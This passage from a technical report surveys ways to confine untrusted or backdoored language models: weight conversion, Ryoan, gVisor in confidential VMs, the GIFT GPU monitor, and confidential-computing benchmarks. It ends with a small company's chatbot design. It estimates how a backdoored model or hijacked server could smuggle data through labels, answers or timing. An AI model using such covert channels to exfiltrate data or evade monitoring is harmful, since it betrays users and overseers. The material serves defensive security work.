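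Batch jobs, which process stored data without anyone waiting for an answer, need fewer of these channels and can stay closest to the original sandbox. The small company could use one to sort each day's support tickets by topic. A script would copy the tickets into a VM with no network connection, and the model would assign each ticket one topic from a fixed list. The script would then copy out the assigned topics and delete the VM.

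Such a job needs no incoming connections, credentials, tools or neighbours, and it may not need a GPU. If the tickets are about as long as the test questions, the spare desktop would take about 47 seconds to read each one and six seconds to write a five-token label. At that speed, it could sort 500 tickets in a little over seven hours, fast enough for a nightly job.

Real customer data enters the VM, so the model could hide some of it in its output. If the model picks each label from a list of 16 topics, a label can carry at most four bits, and 500 labels can carry 250 bytes. That is enough to hide a password, but nobody outside the company sees the labels. A backdoored model could still misfile complaints, though an employee who checks a sample each week might notice. The same setup can work for translating stored documents or summarising old reports, but free text has more room for hidden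 data and false statements than a fixed list.

Internal tools need one more channel so that employees can reach them. A tool that answers questions about the company's manuals can run on one machine that accepts connections only from the office network and can't start any itself. If every user is allowed to read all the manuals, the shared cache reveals little that matters. vLLM's developers say that a server with a single tenant doesn't need separate caches. If the personnel department starts using the same tool for confidential files, that reasoning no longer holds, even though all the users work for one company.

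Larger organisations also run models privately. Zhou and colleagues say that finance, healthcare and government organisations commonly use deployments in an environment the customer controls or audits. The researchers don't measure how well isolated these deployments are, and a private server on a poorly segmented office network could be less secure than a good commercial service.

The website chatbot doesn't belong in this group, because strangers have to reach it and it has to look up their orders. Agents that send email and programming agents that install packages as they work don't belong in it either. A small change can also remove an internal tool from the group. If the manual assistant has to email its answers to customers, for example, it will need a password and an outgoing connection, and any false or manipulated answers will reach people outside the company.

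## What can a service do when it cannot isolate the model fully?

The website chatbot has to answer strangers and use their order records, so the company can't keep it in the test sandbox. Several designs restore some of the isolation, but they slow the chatbot down, cost money or remove features.

### Convert the model offline and serve only the result

The cheapest design uses the sandbox the company already has. The engineer loads the untrusted package there, copies its weights into a safetensors file, which can't hold code, and discards the rest. The company gets everything else the live server needs from sources it has some reason to trust: the inference server software from its developers, and the settings, vocabulary and chat template from the publisher of the original model that the stranger adapted.

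Zhou and colleagues say that an attacker who controls a model's saved weights or loading software may want to put a backdoor in the model or compromise the machine that runs it. Conversion protects the machine but does not remove a backdoor from the model.

The converted file may not be safe either. If the original was a pickle file, hostile code may have run during the conversion and could have written anything to the output. The engineer should check the new file in a fresh VM with a small program that never loads the original. The published description of the model's design gives the name, shape and number format of every matrix. The file's header must list exactly those matrices, and the file's size must match. The 16-bit version should take up 140 gigabytes plus a small header, so any unexplained data is a reason to reject the file. A similar size check on GGUF files could have caught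 the Windows program that an attacker attached to two models.

Hostile code could also change the weights during conversion, so the company has to test the converted files, record their checksums and deploy exactly those files. If the company wants the 35-gigabyte version, the engineer makes it from the checked file with trusted software before the tests begin.

This takes the engineer a few hours for each new version of the model. It works only if the inference server already supports the model's design. If the model needs its own Python code, the weights are unusable without it, so a programmer has to review or rewrite that code. For a small company, choosing another model is usually easier.

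### Ryoan's limits on memory and output

An attacker can take over the inference server with a hostile request even if the model files are clean, so the company also needs a way to confine a program that already has private data.

Lampson's customer had to trust the operating system. Hunt, Zhu and colleagues (2016) tried to remove that requirement in *Ryoan*. Suppose a user sends an email to an outside virus-scanning service. The user trusts neither the scanner nor the owner of the machine it runs on, and the two may be working together.

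Ryoan puts the scanner inside two barriers. The outer one is an enclave, an area of memory that an Intel processor encrypts so that even the operating system can't read it. The inner one is Native Client, a Google sandbox that checks a program's code before loading it and intercepts its requests to the kernel. In a process called remote attestation, the processor also signs a statement of which software it loaded into the enclave, so the user can confirm that Ryoan is running before sending any data.

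The program then has to follow a fixed routine:

1. While it starts up, the program may read files and use the network, because it has no secrets yet.
2. It receives one complete request. From then on, it can't call the operating system at all. Ryoan gives it temporary files in memory and a fixed amount of working space.
3. It returns an answer. Ryoan pads or cuts the answer to a length that depends only on the length of the request, so the length reveals nothing else about the content.
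4. Ryoan erases everything the program changed and restores its state from before the request.

The reset stops hostile code from collecting secrets from many requests or passing one user's data to the next. Restarting the program each time would be very slow. The virus scanner took 24 seconds to load its database but only about 0.12 seconds to check an email. Ryoan instead saves a copy of the start-up state and restores only the parts of memory that changed.

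The program can still send a signal by choosing when to finish. If it can stop at any of eight permitted times, it can reveal log₂ 8 = 3 bits per request. Making every request take the same time would close this channel, but every request would then take as long as the slowest one. Hunt and colleagues left this fix for later work, and they did not try to stop leaks through processor caches.

Ryoan slowed image recognition by 27%, email filtering by 48%, translation by 91% and a health-prediction service by 419%. The health service did very little calculation per request, so Ryoan's fixed overhead made up most of its running time. A language model does a lot of calculation per request, so Ryoan would probably slow it less. However, the prototype could not have run a language model of useful size, because the test laptop allowed enclaves only 128 megabytes of memory and the company's model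 needs more than 270 times as much. Some measurements also relied on simulated hardware features that Intel had not yet released.

The company can still follow some of the rules. If its chatbot padded every reply to the same length and sent it all at once, someone watching the encrypted traffic could no longer work out the text from packet sizes, but customers would have to wait for the whole reply rather than read it as it appeared. Clearing the server's working memory after each reply would prevent one customer's text from staying in a shared cache, but the server would have to process the conversation again at every turn.

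### Edgeless Systems' sandbox inside a confidential VM

Edgeless Systems, a confidential-computing software company, built a similar pair of barriers for language models in its product Continuum. The outer barrier is a confidential VM, whose memory the processor encrypts to keep out the host's operating system, hypervisor and administrators. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* also puts the inference server inside a confidential VM, along with anything else that handles unencrypted prompts, answers or weights.

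Running the inference server in a confidential VM protects the data from the host but gives the server full access to it. Edgeless Systems warns that the server might forward users' input to the service provider. It therefore runs the server in a gVisor sandbox inside the VM rather than relying on code review, which it considers impractical because the code is complex and changes often.

A program on the user's side first checks, through a central attestation service, that the machines are running the expected software, and then encrypts the prompt. Inside the VM, a proxy decrypts the prompt and passes it to the sandbox, and the inference server calculates the answer on the GPU. The proxy encrypts the answer and sends it back. According to Edgeless Systems, the inference server can communicate only with the GPU and the proxy, so it can't write a prompt to the disk or send it over the network.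 The company's Privatemode service also uses gVisor inside a confidential environment.

With the confidential VM keeping the operator out and gVisor containing hostile code, the remaining way for data to leak is through the answers. Each machine handles several users' requests at once, so hostile code in the inference server could copy Alice's prompt into the answer for Bob, who may be the attacker. The proxy would encrypt that answer for Bob and deliver it normally.

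The design also depends on gVisor and the GPU driver. The sandboxed server has to use the GPU, so a serious flaw in the driver could give hostile code control of the VM, including the proxy.

A small company can copy the inner barrier without special hardware. It can run its inference server in a gVisor container with no network connection and use a short trusted program to carry requests in and answers out. This slows the server only slightly, and it blocks the simplest way to steal customers' data.

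### GIFT, which keeps customers apart on one GPU

To stop someone from stealing Alice's prompt through Bob's answer, something other than the inference server has to track which data belongs to which user. Shi, Wang and colleagues built a system that does this on the GPU (*Here is a GIFT*, 2026).

The researchers first demonstrated the danger by using a known flaw in older versions of vLLM to change the server so that it used the first customer's cached data to answer everyone. When two test users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves, both received a reply that greeted Alice. The attack used only normal GPU operations, so a check for suspicious programs on the GPU would have found nothing.

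GIFT relies on the fact that an inference server doesn't need to read a prompt in order to process it. The server decides which requests to combine and where to put the data, while the GPU does the calculations. A question takes this path:

1. The customer's device converts the question into tokens and encrypts them with the customer's own key.
2. The inference server schedules the encrypted tokens as usual.
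3. A small program called the monitor, which runs in a separate VM and has sole control of the GPU, decrypts the tokens and copies them to GPU memory. It records which customer owns each area.
4. Before each GPU operation, the monitor checks who owns the inputs. Each result may depend on the model's weights and one customer's data, and the monitor records that customer as the owner of the result. If an operation would mix two customers' data, the monitor refuses to run it.
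5. The monitor encrypts each finished token with its owner's key and returns it to the inference server.

If a compromised server labels Alice's tokens as Bob's, the decryption fails. If it sends Alice's answer to Bob, he can't decrypt it. The monitor also won't read any GPU memory that has no recorded owner, which stops hostile code from collecting data left by earlier requests.

Tracking the owner of every number would be far too slow. Similar earlier systems on GPUs made programs 2.5 to 5.7 times slower. But the operations in a language model are predictable. When the GPU processes a batch, each customer's data usually occupies its own rows of a matrix, so the monitor needs only one record per row. In one of the paper's examples, tracking takes 2 × B + 1 steps instead of 7 × B × H, where B is the number of rows and H is the number of values in each. With 32 rows of 8,192 values, that is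 65 steps instead of about 1.8 million. The CPU does this work while the GPU is busy with earlier operations.

For each group of tests, the table shows the largest loss of throughput, which is the total work a server completes in a given time. DistServe is a research server that separates reading prompts from writing answers. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them.

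| Set-up | Largest loss compared with the unprotected server |
|---|---|
| GIFT with DistServe | 2.3% |
| GIFT with vLLM | 4.1% |
| GIFT and confidential computing, with vLLM | 3.2% |
| GIFT and confidential computing, with DistServe | 6.7% |
| GIFT and confidential computing, with speculative decoding | 10.7% |

Most of the 10.7% comes from confidential computing. Compared with a server that already used it, GIFT cost at most 2.1%.

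GIFT removes the inference server and its libraries, about 3.6 million lines of code for vLLM, from the trusted computing base. Its monitor has only 5,600 lines, but the base still includes the GPU driver, with 1.4 million lines, and either the host's hypervisor or the confidential-computing hardware. The inference server can't contact the driver directly. It can use only the monitor's 32 functions and the GPU operations that the monitor has approved in advance, so an attacker could not run their own GPU code to flip bits in GPU memory. Shi and colleagues defend trusting the driver by saying that CUDA, NVIDIA's software for GPU programs, has had no publicly reported flaws in a decade. That is a weaker defence, because NVIDIA fixed 98 flaws in its driver the following month.

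Approving operations takes skilled work. The researchers described by hand how data moves through 29 families of operations and used a testing tool to compare the descriptions with the code. Each new kind of operation must be described and tested in the same way. GIFT also does not cover timing leaks, attacks that overload the service or wrong answers.

The design would also require the company to trust its chatbot application with the customers' keys, because the application, not the customer's device, combines the question with the order record. Separate keys and random padding make identical text look different to the server, so it couldn't reuse its processing of the 1,500 tokens of standing instructions across customers. Repeating that processing could add more overhead than the percentages in the table. GIFT is a research system, and a small company would need specialist help to run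 it. Until a supplier offers something similar, the company can reduce accidental mixing by keeping a separate cache for each customer, but this won't stop an attacker who controls the server.

### Confidential computing on GPUs

GIFT and Continuum both use confidential computing to protect data from the machine's operator. NVIDIA first offered it with its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) examines how NVIDIA's confidential computing works.

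The GPU can provide this protection only as part of a confidential VM on a suitable Intel or AMD processor. When the system starts, the GPU driver inside the VM and a small processor on the GPU set up shared secret keys to encrypt the data that passes between them, because someone who controls the host could record that traffic. The GPU decrypts the data before using it, so its memory holds unencrypted data, which a hardware barrier protects from the host. The GPU also has a unique key from the factory, which lets a customer confirm that it is genuine and in the protected mode.

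#### How much speed it costs

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that the protection reduced throughput by less than 7% for most typical language-model queries. Chrapek and colleagues measured an overhead of 4–8% on an H100. Later results vary much more. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested a machine rented from Google and recommends reserving 15–25% extra capacity. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200 and found that the slowdown depends largely on the software.

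| Test | Model | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, H100 | 8 billion parameters | 6.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues, H100 | 70 billion parameters, 4-bit | None measurable |
| Wang and colleagues, H100 | 7 billion parameters | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, H100 | 30 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, B200, standard software | 8 billion parameters | 34–39% |
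| Asad and Grunseid, B200, adapted software | 72 billion parameters, 4-bit | Usually about 1% or less |

Wang and colleagues report larger figures for their two models, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide the difference in speed by the slower speed. The table gives the actual drop in speed, but their figures are the right ones for deciding how much extra capacity to rent.

The test of the 4-bit model with 70 billion parameters may understate how much confidential mode would slow the small company's model, which has the same size and format. The test produced only about 2.5 tokens a second, while an H100 could in principle reach about 96. Asad and Grunseid found that every command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one of their tests, the server sent about 185 commands each time it generated the next tokens, which added 2.28 milliseconds. At 2.5 tokens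 a second, each token takes 400 milliseconds, so the delay would add less than 1%. At 96 tokens a second, each token takes about 10.4 milliseconds, and the same delay would reduce the speed by about 18%.

Software can avoid most of this delay by sending the GPU many commands in one package. The GPU also often waits for the CPU to collect each token before starting the next, and Asad and Grunseid's adapted software removed that wait. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting a small loss, but they also published the poor results for standard software. The company should plan for a loss of up to a fifth and measure it on its own server.

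#### Why it does not restrain a hostile model

Confidential computing treats the host as the attacker. Gu and colleagues list a hostile operating system, hypervisor or administrator, and someone with physical access to the machine, among the threats it is meant to stop. Everything inside the confidential VM is trusted. The VM contains the private data and has full authority to configure the GPU, so an attacker who takes over the VM also defeats the GPU's protection.

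A compromised model package runs inside that VM, so its code can read the same memory as the inference server. The encryption doesn't prevent this, because the processor decrypts data for any program inside the VM. If the VM has a network connection, the code can also send the data out. The break-in at NEAR AI followed this pattern, since the attacker got in through the inference server's software.

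Attestation doesn't help here either, because it proves that the VM started with particular software, not that the software is safe. If the company approves a package with a backdoor, attestation will confirm that the approved package is running.

The protection can make hostile code harder to investigate. Anthropic notes that debugging and tracing features are off inside these environments, which makes it impossible to monitor or alter a program's execution from outside. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's tool for recording GPU activity also turns off its detailed tracing, to prevent leaks. An investigator looking for a hidden miner would therefore have less evidence, but could still check the GPU's power use, which confidential mode hardly changes.

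Confidential computing is useful to a company that rents a machine from someone it doesn't fully trust, and it can also help one that buys answers from a hosted model. If the model's provider includes the model's files in the attestation, the customer can check that nobody has replaced them with a cheaper version. Zhou and colleagues found that customers can't adopt any of the hardware or cryptographic protections against a provider on their own, so the company would have to choose a provider that offers them.

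### Ordinary limits

Some of the most useful protections need no new technology. They reduce what an attacker who gets into the server can gain.

Giving each tenant a whole GPU removes the neighbouring tenant who could receive a covert signal or read leftover data. This matters even more when tenants would otherwise share a GPU through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which lets several programs use one GPU at the same time. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) calls the service unsuitable for multiple tenants because it doesn't fully separate their memory. However, with a dedicated GPU, the company pays even when nobody is using it. Some suppliers combine a dedicated machine with confidential computing. Cohere's *Security Model* describes such a service and lists side-channel attacks as a remaining risk.

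Short-lived access keys limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. Suppose hostile code steals a key that allows one order lookup a second. If the key never expires, the thief can copy 86,400 orders a day. If it expires after 15 minutes, the thief gets at most 900. If it also works only for the customer who is signed in, the thief gets only that customer's orders. However, the application has to keep requesting new keys, so the chatbot stops working if the system that issues them fails.

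NVIDIA describes an egress allowlist, or list of permitted destinations, for its NemoClaw framework. An agent can contact only a gateway, and the gateway forwards requests only to an approved model. NVIDIA says these layers would keep the model's requests inside the private network even if someone misconfigured the system. The NemoClaw flaw that researchers disclosed in August 2026 involved a different path, between the sandbox and its host, so an operator should test local connections as well as external ones.

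Quotas limit how many questions a customer can ask and how long the answers can be. They prevent strangers from using the chatbot as a free model. They also slow down anyone smuggling data out in its answers or guessing what is in a shared cache.

Spending alarms help protect against automatic scaling, which rents more GPUs when the existing ones are busy. Seven extra H100s would cost about $1,400 over a 48-hour weekend at $4.18 per GPU per hour, the median price in Basu's survey. An alarm doesn't prevent that cost if nobody reads it until Monday, so the company also needs a hard limit on the number of GPUs.

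### The company's production design

The company expects about 1,000 questions a day, with answers of up to 500 tokens. One H100 running at 27% of its theoretical speed could write half a million tokens in about five and a half hours, even if it handled the questions one at a time. The company therefore needs only one GPU and can afford to lose some speed to better security. It could divide the service like this:

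| Part | What the company allows | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Model files | Converted weights that passed the tests; the original publisher's chat template | Custom code; automatic updates |
| Inference server | A whole GPU in its own VM; text requests from the application | Outgoing connections; stored keys; image uploads |
| Application | One signed-in customer's orders; separate caches for different customers | Access to the whole order database |
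| Outgoing messages | Fixed email templates, sent only to the address on the account | Free-form emails; refunds without an employee's approval |
| Gateway | 30 questions per customer per day | Anonymous use; logs that contain full conversations |
| Budget | One GPU | Automatic scaling |

The application, which the company wrote and can review, does everything that needs a credential. It finds the customer's order, adds the record to the prompt and checks the answer before displaying it. It should also remove any link that doesn't lead to the company's website. The inference server runs in a gVisor container inside its VM, and the engineer replaces the VM with a clean copy every night. An attacker would then have to break in again the next day, which may be easy if nobody has fixed the flaw.

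Confidential computing is optional. It is worth the lost speed if the company rents the GPU and worries about the cloud provider's staff. If the company has time to set up only one more protection, it should block the inference server's outgoing connections, because that protects against a hostile model.

A backdoor could still change the chatbot's answers. Someone who knows the trigger can type it into the website, but the prompt contains only that person's own orders, so there is little to steal. The danger is greater if an attacker can put the trigger in text that the application adds to another customer's prompt, such as a product review. The chatbot could then tell that customer something false about a refund or a delivery. Removing links makes such an attack less profitable, but the customer would still see the false statement.

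An attacker who exploits a new flaw in the inference server could read the questions and order records that pass through it until someone noticed. Because the server has no outgoing connection, the attacker would have to collect the data through the chatbot's answers. At roughly four characters a token, 30 answers of 500 tokens contain about 60,000 characters. If a typical question and order record take up 500 characters, one account could collect about 120 customers' data in a day, and an attacker with ten accounts could collect all 1,000 of the day's questions. The company should therefore limit new accounts as well as questions, and check answers for another customer's name or order number, although this check would miss encoded data.
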